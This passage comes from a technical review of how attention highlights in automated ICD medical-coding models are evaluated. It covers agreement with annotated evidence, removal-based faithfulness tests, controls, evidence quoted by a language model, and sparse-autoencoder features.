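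They conclude that attention highlights don't align with human explanations, and describe PLM-ICD's highlights in one case study as randomly distributed. The overall results don't support the idea that the highlights are random. A random tenth of the tokens should include about a tenth of the marked tokens, but with position taken into account, the top tenth by attention included 22% of the marked tokens for CAML, 32% for PLM-ICD and 37% for LAAT.

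There also seems to be a problem with the matching. When the models highlighted 90% of all tokens, they should have included nearly all the marked evidence. But recall was only 53% for CAML, 51% for LAAT and 34% for PLM-ICD when position was taken into account, and still only about 80% when it wasn't. Either the models gave their lowest weights to much of the evidence, or the program missed many correct matches, perhaps because the positions in the annotations and the processed text didn't line up. The second explanation is more likely. If so, matching errors have made the attention scores too low.

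The references also differ. RD-IV-10 includes whole sentences, drugs and indirect signs, which a model that puts most of its weight on "hypertension" will not cover. The plausibility scores of 37% and 9% for PLM-ICD's attention therefore each apply only to one combination of highlight length, reference and scoring program.

### Training a model on marked evidence

Researchers can also use marked evidence to train the model. Cheng and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

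$$L = L_{\text{codes}} + \lambda L_{\text{evidence}}$$

The first term is large when the model predicts the wrong codes, and the second is large when its attention weights differ from the coders' marks. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The model therefore learns both to assign codes and to put its attention weight on the words that coders would mark.

This raised EffectiveCAN's token F1 from 36.2% to 43.0%. In an earlier experiment with a smaller $\lambda$, the benefit came only with a fairly large number of charts. The score on the development set was 32.0% without marked evidence, 33.2% with 121 charts and 36.2% with 181. The F1 for the codes themselves stayed at about 58%.

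The better highlights could mean that the model had learned to use better evidence, or only that its attention had learned to point at the words people like to see. Edin and colleagues' results suggest the second. They compared models trained with and without marked evidence, using several methods to find the important tokens:

| Method | Without marked evidence | With marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
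| Attention | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Input × gradient | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| DeepLift | 31.2% | 31.3% |

The last three methods estimate how much each token affects the prediction, rather than reading the attention weights directly. If training had changed which words the model relied on, the scores for these methods should have risen too, but they barely changed. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrects weaknesses of attention as an explanation and doesn't improve the model's underlying logic. The scores support this explanation but don't prove it, because the methods are imperfect.

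A hospital may not need to train its model on marked evidence. AttInGrad reached 41.5% on a model trained without it, almost as high as attention on the model trained with it. The hospital would still need some marked notes to set the threshold and check the result.

If a model was trained on evidence marked by MDACE's annotators, a high score on MDACE's test notes partly shows that it has learned their habits, including leaving modifiers unmarked. Researchers who report such a score should also test the model on evidence marked by other people.

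### Evidence found by a language model

For each code, Li and colleagues gave Gemini the note, the code and its description, and asked it to select the text related to that code. Unlike the coding models, Gemini didn't have to work out which codes applied. It also had no information about how CAML, LAAT or PLM-ICD had reached their predictions.

The evidence Gemini quotes therefore can't explain the coding models' predictions. Gemini would quote "atrial fibrillation" from the note even if PLM-ICD had assigned that code because of the words "Tuesday clinic", or if the code had been chosen at random. The quotation can still help a coder check the code, but an interface should label it "supporting text found by a second model", not "why the system chose this code".

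The wording of the request is also a concern when the code is wrong, because the model is told to return related text and isn't given the option of answering that there is none. It might then return something loosely related, such as a symptom or a drug, and make the wrong code look better supported than it is. Li and colleagues scored Gemini only on codes from the hospital's lists, so their results don't show how often this happens. A hospital could find out by asking the model for evidence for a sample of deliberately wrong codes and counting how often it returns any.

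Gemini's score also depended on how closely it followed the annotators' style. When Li and colleagues added annotations from five other notes to the request, its position-independent token F1 for hypertension rose from 32% to 66%. This was mostly because Gemini quoted less. The number of unmarked tokens it selected fell from 434 to 94, while the number of correct tokens stayed about the same (88 instead of 92, with position taken into account).

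For long-term anticoagulant use, the same change raised the score from 43% to 55%. But the examples for that code included aspirin and Plavix, so some of the improvement may have come from copying the annotators' mistake.

How Li and colleagues processed the quotations also made a large difference. The program that matched inexact quotations to the note sometimes chose a long, unrelated passage. In a separate round of tests, Gemini scored 21% when the researchers kept all of these passages and 41% when they kept only exact matches. A paper that reports a language model's score should explain what happened to quotations that weren't in the note.

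Li and colleagues also used Gemini's quotations to train coding models. Adding the quotations as a second training target for PLM-ICD's attention raised its token F1 only from 12.2% to 13.2%, with 50 highlighted tokens. They got better results by training a model to find passages in the note and label each one with a code, so that the labelled passages also determine the list of codes. This model's span F1 was 30.6%, compared with 23.0% for Gemini.

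This design links the evidence to the code more closely than a second model can, because the model assigns a code only by labelling a passage. It still doesn't show why the model chose that label, which may depend on the words around the passage. In the same experiment, its F1 was slightly lower than that of the PLM-ICD model when pooled over all codes (67.8% versus 68.2%), and much lower when every code counted equally (53.5% versus 61.1%).

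### Running the comparison

The first step is to test the scoring program, which takes only a few minutes. If the program receives the whole note as a highlight, recall should be 100%. If it receives the marked evidence, precision and recall should both be 100%. Any other result means that the program has lost text or shifted positions, most likely when it removed punctuation or split words into pieces.

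The highlights should be about as long as the marked evidence. Tuning the highlighting threshold on separate marked notes usually ensures this. If a paper must use a fixed length, it should report the highest F1 possible at that length next to the actual score. Readers could then compare the 8.8% with a maximum of roughly 15% rather than 100%.

The model's score is much easier to interpret alongside two others: that of a second annotator on the same notes, calculated with the same program, and that of a text search, the same control as in an expert review, using the same rules for position. If the model scores 40%, the search 38% and the second annotator 55%, the highlights are not far from human performance but hardly better than the search.

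Hospitals that mark their own notes should decide in advance whether drugs, symptoms and test results count as evidence. Complete annotation is better for scoring, but it is slow. A reasonable compromise is for the coder to mark sufficient evidence for each code. A text search can then find other mentions of the same words, and the coder only has to confirm that each refers to the patient's current condition. Correct highlights on these mentions no longer count as errors.

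## Testing whether the model relied on the highlighted words

A highlight can match the coders' evidence word for word even if the model would have assigned the same code without those words. The model's equations partly show whether the words mattered, but researchers also have to change or remove the words and run the model again.

### A weight is not a contribution

As the earlier pneumonia example showed, a word with a high attention weight can contribute little to the prediction. Before the final sigmoid, CAML's score for a code is a sum over the positions in the note:

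$$z_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell^\top h_n) + b_\ell$$

Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$, which can also be negative. In this invented example, the code is again pneumonia:

| Position | Weight | $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| antibiotics | 0.11 | 6 | 0.66 |
| unlikely | 0.11 | −4 | −0.44 |

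Attention weights are never negative, so a highlight can't show whether a word raised or lowered the code's score. For example, "antibiotics" and "unlikely" would appear in the same shade, although the first raises the score and the second lowers it.

Printing the contributions instead of the weights takes one extra multiplication per position, and for CAML the contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from the constant. But because each position also carries information from other words, the contributions show which positions the last layer used, not which words in the note the information came from.

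### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested attention on eight text-classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should not lead to the same prediction. The weights largely failed both tests.

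Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five tasks using hospital notes. Three used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 groups of conditions ("phenotypes") a patient had. The other two used records from Massachusetts General Hospital to predict complications after hip and knee surgery.

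The first test used Kendall's tau to measure how well the attention weights agreed with gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. Kendall's tau is 1 if both methods rank the words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The test covered several models, including an LSTM, which reads words in context, and a simpler model that processes each word separately.

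They also replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights from a logistic regression on word counts, without retraining the LSTM. The last two columns show the effect on the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), where higher is better. Ranges cover patients with and without the outcome.

| Task | Agreement with gradients, LSTM | Agreement with gradients, word-by-word model | PR AUC, learned weights | PR AUC, replaced weights |
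|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Phenotypes | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.24 means that, ignoring ties, attention and gradients rank a random pair of words in the same order 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The word-by-word model's tau of 0.89 corresponds to about 94%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from mixing information between positions, which LAAT and PLM-ICD also do.

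Jain and colleagues then shuffled each note's attention weights 100 times without changing the rest of the model. In most cases, the prediction hardly changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. In one published example, the output was 0.694 with the original weights and 0.699 with the alternative ones. They concluded that nobody can say a model made a prediction *because* it attended to certain words.

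The phenotype results are the most relevant to ICD coding, and they are weaker evidence against attention than the results for the other tasks. Replacing the learned weights lowered the PR AUC from 0.58 to 0.48, the largest drop of the five tasks, so the learned weights did matter for phenotypes. The model had only one set of weights per note, shared by all 25 phenotypes. Label-wise attention has a separate set for each code, so it might do better or worse on the same tests.

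Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace produced the alternative weights. (Wiegreffe was also one of CAML's developers.) A model's attention layer and its other layers learn together, so inserting new weights separately for each note creates a combination that a trained model might never produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

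Their own experiments included predicting from MIMIC-III discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes and whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The scores are F1.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM with equal weights on all words | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| LSTM trained to predict the same but attend differently | 0.775 | 0.942 |
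| Word-by-word model with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word model that learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word model with the first LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model with weights from an LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The first two rows show that the LSTM did better with learned attention weights than with equal ones. If equal weights had worked just as well, there would be no reason to examine the learned ones. The LSTM's weights also helped a much simpler model that doesn't use context, so they contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis.

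The third row supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that a complete, properly trained model can attend to quite different words and still predict equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that such alternative weights are poor guides for the word-by-word model. This was true for diabetes, where that model's F1 was 0.503, and for two non-medical tasks of judging whether a text was positive or negative. But for anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. The 0.503 also comes from a more extreme version of the alternative model, which itself had an F1 of 0.690 on diabetes, rather than from the version that scored 0.775.

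They also trained the ordinary LSTM eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied considerably between these runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter use this to argue that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were less remarkable than they looked. The variation is another problem for someone reading the highlights, because retraining the same model on the same data could change which words are highlighted.

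The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true account of how a model reached its prediction.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the later work. In 2019, Serrano and Smith found that removing the inputs with the largest gradients changed a model's decision more easily than removing those with the most attention. Vashishth and others pointed out that the early papers had all tested one type of task, and that attention seemed more explanatory in other types. In 2021, Neely and others found that many importance measures hardly agree with one another. Low agreement between attention and gradients therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and this weakens the first of Jain and Wallace's tests. A 2022 review still treated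 whether attention explains a model's decisions as an open question.

Only a test on a particular coding model can show whether it relied on the words it highlighted. Edin and colleagues found no medical-coding study before theirs that had measured this reliance, which is called faithfulness.

### Removing the highlighted words

The usual tests compare the model's probability for a code before and after someone edits the note:

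$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full note}) - p(\text{note without the highlight})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full note}) - p(\text{highlight alone})$$

If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower the code's probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it very little (low sufficiency). The name "sufficiency" is confusing because words that are sufficient in the everyday sense score near zero.

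The earlier example of the model that assigned atrial fibrillation because of the Tuesday clinic might give these invented results:

| Highlight | Full note | Without the highlight | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| atrial fibrillation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Tuesday clinic | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The tests correctly identify "Tuesday clinic", which every coder would reject, as the faithful highlight.

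Longer highlights tend to do better on both tests, because removing more text takes away more evidence and keeping more text preserves more of it. Edin and colleagues therefore average over many lengths. For comprehensiveness, they replace the top token with a mask (a placeholder that hides the word), then the top two, and so on up to 100. They express each drop as a share of the original probability and take the average. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30 after masking one, two and three tokens, the relative drops are 11%, 50% and 67%, and the score for those three steps is 0.43. For sufficiency, they mask everything except the top tokens. If masking raises the probability, they count the change as zero, so the score can't identify words that counted against the code.

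Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They measured precision, rather than probabilities, among the model's five most probable codes (for models that cover only the 50 most frequent codes) or eight (for models that cover all codes). When PLM-ICD received only the 200 tokens with the most attention, 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% with the 50 most frequent codes and 25% with all codes. Most of the information used for its top predictions was therefore in a small part of the note.

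When Li and colleagues instead removed the most-attended tokens, LAAT's precision generally fell the most. PLM-ICD's fell less than LAAT's, and on the two MIMIC-III datasets it also fell less than CAML's. So PLM-ICD could code fairly well from its highlighted tokens, but it could also manage without them. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps PLM-ICD find useful information in the remaining text. Another possibility is that its attention weights missed some of the words it was already using. The highlights could be faithful under the first explanation but not under the second, and these results don't show which is right.

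Precision over the top eight codes may also miss some effects of removing words. If removing words lowers a code's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 but the code stays in the top eight, that drop doesn't change the precision. Researchers who want to know whether the highlighted words affected one code should report the change in that code's probability.

### Repeated mentions and cut-up notes

Discharge summaries often mention the same disease several times, which can make comprehensiveness look low even when the highlight is faithful. Suppose a note mentions atrial fibrillation four times, and each mention has an attention weight of 0.2 and a $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ of 5. The rest of the note has the remaining weight of 0.2 but contributes nothing to the score, and the constant $b_\ell$ is −2. The score is then 4 × 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

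After someone deletes a mention, softmax shares out its weight among the remaining tokens, so the other mentions count for more than before. Assuming that the other vectors stay the same, the results are:

| Mentions deleted | Combined weight of the remaining mentions | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
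| 4 | 0 | −2.00 | 0.12 |

Deleting one of these four mentions causes a drop of only 0.03, even though the model depends entirely on them. The deletion test therefore understates how much the model relies on the disease name. Subtracting the mention's contribution of 1 from the score would have predicted a fall to 0.73, so the contribution overstates the effect of deleting one mention.

It helps to run the test twice, first removing only the highlighted words, then removing every occurrence of them and their common abbreviations. If the probability falls only in the second test, the highlighted words were one of several interchangeable mentions. If it falls in neither, the model had other evidence, such as a drug, or didn't need the disease name at all.

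A more basic objection is that the edited notes are unlike anything in the model's training data. Two hundred scattered words, or a few words among two thousand masks, don't resemble a discharge summary. A large drop in probability may mean that the edit removed evidence the model relied on, or only that the model behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar input.

Deleting words can also change the meaning of what remains. CAML's preprocessing removes punctuation, so "No pneumonia. Chest pain on exertion" reaches the model as "no pneumonia chest pain on exertion". Deleting "pneumonia" leaves "no chest pain on exertion", which negates a symptom the patient has. Replacing the word with a mask avoids this problem, but the model still has to interpret the mask.

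For a small number of cases, a person can rewrite the passage instead, such as by changing "atrial fibrillation" to "seasonal allergies" wherever it appears. The result still reads like a note, although a mention of an anticoagulant elsewhere may look odd. If deletion, masking and rewriting all lower the probability, the drop is unlikely to be due to strange input.

Comparing scores between models is riskier than comparing highlighting methods on the same model. Suppose two models both give hypertension a probability of 0.90 for a note, but for an empty note one gives it 0.50, because hypertension is common, and the other gives it 0.05. Removing all the evidence might lower the first model's probability by 0.40 and the second's by 0.85, even if both models' highlights were perfect. Edin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using a closely related score to compare models. The same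 caution applies to the comparison between LAAT and PLM-ICD.

### Attention, gradients and AttInGrad

The high-attention words in a note are often not the ones with large gradients. Edin and colleagues noticed that both kinds of method made mistakes, but rarely the same ones, and designed AttInGrad to combine them. For code $\ell$ and token $n$, the score is

$$\alpha_{\ell,n}\cdot\left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial \hat{y}_\ell}{\partial x_n}\right\rVert_2.$$

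The first factor is the attention weight. The second is a highlighting method in its own right, called input × gradient. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry (⊙) and takes the length of the result. The first vector, $x_n$, represents the token before the model mixes in any context. The second, written as a fraction, is the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction changes as each number in $x_n$ changes.

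In an invented example for atrial fibrillation:

| Token | Attention | Input × gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| fibrillation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| apixaban (an anticoagulant) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

Attention ranks the comma first and input × gradient ranks apixaban first, but only "fibrillation" scores high on both. Like attention scores, AttInGrad scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the code.

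Edin and colleagues compared the methods on their version of PLM-ICD, using the MDACE test notes and ten training runs. AttInGrad was more faithful than attention on both removal tests, and its highlights agreed better with human-marked evidence, so it is the better choice for a hospital that now shows plain attention. Compared with the gradient-based methods, it had better comprehensiveness but slightly worse sufficiency, so the results don't establish that it is more faithful than gradients alone.

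They also report that AttInGrad, used on a model trained to ignore irrelevant tokens, did better on both tests than attention used on a model trained with human-marked evidence. The attention-based combination had twice the sufficiency score, where lower is better. Their warning about comparing different models applies here. The first model had also been trained to make the same predictions with about 90% of the tokens masked, so the masked notes in the test may have resembled its training data more than the other model's.

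The results for attention and AttInGrad varied about three times as much between training runs as those for the gradient-based methods. In runs where attention favoured punctuation and similar tokens, its comprehensiveness was lower too. Edin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, and that nothing in training determines which positions it uses. If so, the last layer may depend on what is stored at a comma's position, but deleting the comma from the note has little effect because the words that supplied the information are still there. This would explain how a high attention weight can accurately reflect the last layer's calculation but be a poor guide to which words affected the prediction.

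Removing one word at a time and recording the change seems more straightforward, but it requires a separate run of the model for every token and has the same trouble with repeated mentions. Methods that remove many combinations of words handle repetition better, but they are slow. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, took Edin and colleagues about 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor.

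### The controls

A removal score means little without a comparison. The simplest control is to remove the same number of random tokens from the same note many times. If the highlight were no better than random, removing it would have only a 1% chance of lowering the code's probability more than every one of 99 random removals. The CoLa-ICD study made a similar comparison for rare codes, and removing the highlighted span had about three times the effect of removing a random one.

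Completely random tokens are too weak a baseline, however. Nearly a third of the tokens in the MDACE test notes are punctuation or similar, so a random set will contain many tokens whose removal would affect hardly any model. Random medical terms from the same note, in runs as long as the highlighted phrases, are a fairer comparison. Words found by searching the note for the code's name are a stronger one. If removing those words lowers the code's probability more than removing the highlighted words does, the search is a better guide to what the model used.

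Two other controls change the model instead of the note. Chaszczewicz describes their best-known use, a 2018 study in which Adebayo and others tested methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They compared the highlights from a properly trained model with those from a model whose learned numbers they had replaced with random ones, and with those from a model trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed. With the others, the highlights looked much the same even when the model could do no better than guess.

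The **untrained model** has the same design as the coding model but random weights instead of learned ones. PLM-ICD needs two versions of this control because its encoder was trained on biomedical text before it was trained to assign codes. One version randomises all the weights, and the other keeps the pretrained encoder and randomises only the layers that assign codes. If the second version still produces convincing highlights, such highlights can't be evidence that the trained model learned to assign codes.

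To build the **shuffled-label model**, researchers give every training note the codes from another patient's stay and train as usual. The codes keep their frequencies and still occur in realistic combinations, but they are unrelated to the text. The researchers then extract highlights from unseen notes, using the original highlighting rule. Raters or the scoring program should score these highlights much worse than the real model's. This control requires a full training run, which took Edin and colleagues about eight hours for a standard model.

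Description matching and quotations from a separate language model would fail both controls automatically, because neither uses the coding model.

Passing these controls shows that the highlights depend on what the model learned, but not that they identify the right words. A method that fails them on one task isn't necessarily insensitive to the model on every task. Chaszczewicz cites later work showing that, for some tasks, a network's design can produce sensible-looking highlights before any training.

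Researchers can run the removal tests with PyHealth, a software library for machine learning on health data that includes an evaluator for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An example in its documentation ignores predictions with a probability below 0.6. Some threshold is sensible, because a code's probability can barely fall if it starts at 0.02. The tests also work on wrong predictions, since they don't need marked evidence or a correct code.

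### When plausibility and faithfulness disagree

Researchers should run the removal tests on the same cases that the experts rated. Each case then belongs in one of four groups:

| | Removing the highlight matters much more than the controls | Removing the highlight matters no more than the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts accept the highlight** | The model probably relied on words that support the code | The words may help a coder check the code, but they are no reason to trust the model |
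| **Experts reject the highlight** | The model probably relied on something a coder wouldn't use, so developers should investigate | The highlight is no use to the coder and says little about the model |

The top right group is the most likely to mislead. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may persuade a coder to accept a wrong code. Researchers should check for repeated mentions before putting a case in this group, because a faithful highlight can end up there if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the note.

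In the bottom left group, which would include the highlight on "Tuesday clinic", the highlighting method has worked, because it has exposed a problem with the model. Developers who choose the method with the best expert ratings may be choosing the one that best hides such problems.

In the bottom right group, the highlighting method may have failed even though the model used good evidence. Trying another method on the same prediction is a better first step than retraining the model.

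A paper should report how many cases fall into each group, because separate totals may not show the overlap. If experts accept 70% of a model's highlights and 60% of the highlights pass the removal test, anywhere from 30% to 60% could meet both criteria.

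## Explaining odd highlights without inventing a medical reason

A reviewer who knows the code can find a medical reason for many words. If the code is heart failure, "furosemide" makes sense because it removes excess fluid, "creatinine" because a weak heart can harm the kidneys, "salt" because patients have to limit it, and "pillows" because many patients can't sleep lying flat. But all four words would make just as much sense for chronic kidney disease. These explanations are medically sound for both conditions, but they came from the reviewer and aren't evidence of how the model arrived at the code.

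The physician who rated CAML's snippets was in this position, since Mullenbach and colleagues gave him each code and its description. One method in that study, description matching, only compares words, so its choices can't have been based on medical reasoning. For "foreign body in main bronchus", it chose a snippet whose middle four words were "your body maintain your", from an unrelated sentence about blood pressure medication.

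A medical reason is easier to invent for its systolic heart failure snippet, whose middle four words were "artery systolic pressure is". In the code, "systolic" means that the heart pumps too weakly, while in the note it describes the pressure in the artery to the lungs. Heart failure often raises that pressure, so a physician who saw only these four words might well have approved them, but the next word in the note is "normal".

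For the same code, CAML's attention highlighted "to severe mitral regurgitation", a leaking heart valve. A weak, stretched heart can pull the valve open, and a valve that leaks for years can weaken the heart. A reviewer could therefore explain the highlight as either a result or a cause of heart failure, without learning anything about the attention layer. The physician rejected both snippets, so a reviewer who knows the code can still reject a highlight.

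### Drugs and related illnesses

*The Anatomy of Evidence* describes three cases in which a model highlighted the name of the condition and a second, odder word. It highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, along with "shingles". It highlighted "ACE", as in ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, along with "hypertension". For depressive disorder, it highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression".

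There are at least three ways to read "acyclovir":

- **Indirect evidence.** Doctors often prescribe the drug for shingles, so a patient who takes it may well have the disease.
- **Co-occurrence.** The drug and the code often appeared together in the training notes, so the model raises the code's probability whenever it finds the drug. But acyclovir also treats cold sores and genital herpes, and many transplant patients take it to prevent infections.
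- **Later treatment.** The physician diagnosed shingles and then ordered the drug. The order adds nothing to the diagnosis that is already in the note.

The reviewer can usually tell from the note when a drug was given. *The Anatomy of Evidence* argues that a drug from before the hospital stay suggests a disease but shouldn't be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't count as an explanation. The later drug can still help a model predict the code, because the model reads the whole summary after the stay is over.

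Co-occurrence is harder to rule out. In a sense it is always the right reading, because training gives the model nothing else to learn from. The practical question is whether the model has also learned when the drug points to shingles and when it doesn't. These invented probabilities for the shingles code show which edits to the note would help:

| Version of the note | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
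| "Shingles, started acyclovir" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Shingles" | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "Started acyclovir" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Acyclovir to prevent infection after transplant" | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Deleting the drug hardly matters for either model, so the highlighted "acyclovir" was mostly redundant. Deleting "shingles" doesn't separate the models, because a physician who saw an unexplained prescription for acyclovir might suspect shingles too. Only the last edit, which gives the drug a different purpose, shows that model A ignores the purpose. That model will assign shingles to transplant patients who have never had it. (A coder would object to both models in the third row, since a prescription isn't a documented diagnosis.)

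The same approach works for "ACE". ACE inhibitors treat heart failure as well as hypertension, so a researcher can replace every mention of hypertension with heart failure and leave the drug in place. If the hypertension code keeps its high probability, the model is treating the drug as a sign of hypertension regardless of why it was prescribed. ACE is also a brand of elastic bandage, so changing "ACE inhibitor" to "ACE wrap" tests whether the model uses the word after "ACE". To test timing, the researcher can move the drug from the list of home medications to the treatments started after the diagnosis. If the probability doesn't change, the model isn't using the timing.

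When the model highlights "anxiety" for a depression code, the medical link is real but doesn't help the coder, because anxiety disorders have their own codes. Many people with depression are also anxious, and the model may have learned that the two illnesses go together. The highlight may also have little to do with anxiety. Notes often list the two illnesses side by side, and the vector for "anxiety" can carry information from the word "depression" next to it.

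Two edits would help here. The first removes every mention of depression and its treatment but keeps "anxiety". If the model still assigns depressive disorder, it is using anxiety as a sign of depression. The second changes only "anxiety, depression" to "asthma, depression". If "asthma" is now highlighted, the word's position matters more than its meaning.

### Looking for a wound infection in the word "and"

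Some highlights contain nothing medical. Wu and colleagues first describe a note in which attention highlighted "and" for code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. They suspected that the highlight was sound and that the evidence was in the vector the model had computed for "and".

That vector is a list of 768 numbers, and the model needs it to represent far more than 768 concepts. According to a theory called superposition, the model stores each concept as a pattern across all the numbers and adds the patterns together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller neural network that tries to undo this addition. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each token's vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

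$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength in this token, which can't be negative, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is small when the sum is close to the original vector. The second is small when the strengths have a small total, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

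An invented example uses the vector (2.2, 1.6) and a dictionary with three patterns: "wound" is (1, 0), "fever" is (0, 1) and "joining word" is (0.6, 0.8). The vector equals 2.2 of "wound" plus 1.6 of "fever", and it also equals 1 of "wound" plus 2 of "joining word". The autoencoder's training favours the second version because its strengths add up to 3 rather than 3.8, but a smaller total doesn't guarantee that the coding model works that way.

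Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the vectors of a PLM-ICD-type model. The features start without names. To find out what one means, the researchers list the tokens where it is strongest, then subtract it from the vectors and record which codes' probabilities fall the most. They interpreted one feature in the vector for "and" as failure of wound healing.

Small words can probably carry this kind of information. In an earlier version of the dictionary, a feature for depression was also strong in the word "social", which seems unrelated until one sees that "depression" comes just before the heading "social history" in the text. The strongest token for a feature about caesarean sections was "so", in a sentence about fetal distress. A reviewer who dismissed such highlights as nonsense could be rejecting a fairly accurate sign of where the model had stored the evidence.

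### What "recovered" means

To test the idea on more than one example, Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 stop words (very common words such as "and" and "of") that attention had marked as highly relevant to some code. For each one, they took the strongest features in its vector, those above the 96.5th percentile for that token. Each feature had a list of the ten codes whose probability fell most when the researchers removed that feature. If the stop word's code was on *any* of these lists, they counted it as recovered.

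The study compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder with four simpler ways of splitting up a vector. The L1 autoencoder is the one described above, and SPINE uses a different penalty. Of the simpler methods, identity treats each number in the vector as a feature, PCA and ICA are standard statistical methods, and the fourth uses random patterns.

| Method | Stop words recovered | Recovered with lists from the steering test | Odd one out found by experts |
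|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 | 91% | 55% | 49% |
| Sparse autoencoder, SPINE | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| Identity | 61% | 26% | 45% |
| PCA | 53% | 32% | 41% |
| ICA | 40% | 29% | 45% |
| Random patterns | 37% | 26% | 44% |

In the 91% figure, a stop word counts as recovered if removing one of its features tends to lower the code's probability. This is useful for understanding the model, but no person judged whether the features had anything to do with the codes, so a feature that passes this test might still mean nothing to a physician.

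The rule also makes it easy to recover a stop word by chance. The top 3.5% of 6,144 features is up to 215 features, each with a list of ten codes, which gives up to 2,150 places for the model's 3,681 codes. If the codes were drawn at random, a stop word would have up to a 44% chance of being recovered. The simpler methods had only about 768 features, so each stop word got at most 27 lists and about a 7% chance. A sparse autoencoder may have far fewer than 215 features above zero in a given token, which would reduce this advantage. Random patterns with a dictionary of 6,144 would have been a fairer comparison.

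Another problem is that the stop words seem to come from the same notes as the lists. If removing a feature from "and" lowered the probability of wound infection in one note, that result could have put wound infection on the feature's list. The stop word would then be recovered partly because of its own effect on the list. Using separate notes to build the lists and to choose the stop words would prevent this.

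The steering test partly answers these objections. The researchers fed the model a blank note, raised one feature at a time to a high value, and recorded which codes became more probable. They then repeated the stop-word test with lists made this way. SPINE still recovered 89%, compared with 26% for random patterns. This is the paper's best evidence that SPINE's features are linked to particular codes. The L1 version, which had produced the headline figure of 91%, fell to 55%.

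For the last column, a licensed physician and a medical scientist in training, both collaborators on the project, saw five tokens with some surrounding text and had to find the odd one out. Four were the strongest tokens for one feature and the fifth was random, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The experts identified the random token 49% of the time for L1 and 56% for SPINE, but also 44% for random patterns, so they could often see a common theme in tokens that a random pattern had brought together. With 100 features per method, even the 12-point gap between SPINE and random patterns could be due to chance. The experts weren't asked whether a feature explained why attention had highlighted a particular stop word.

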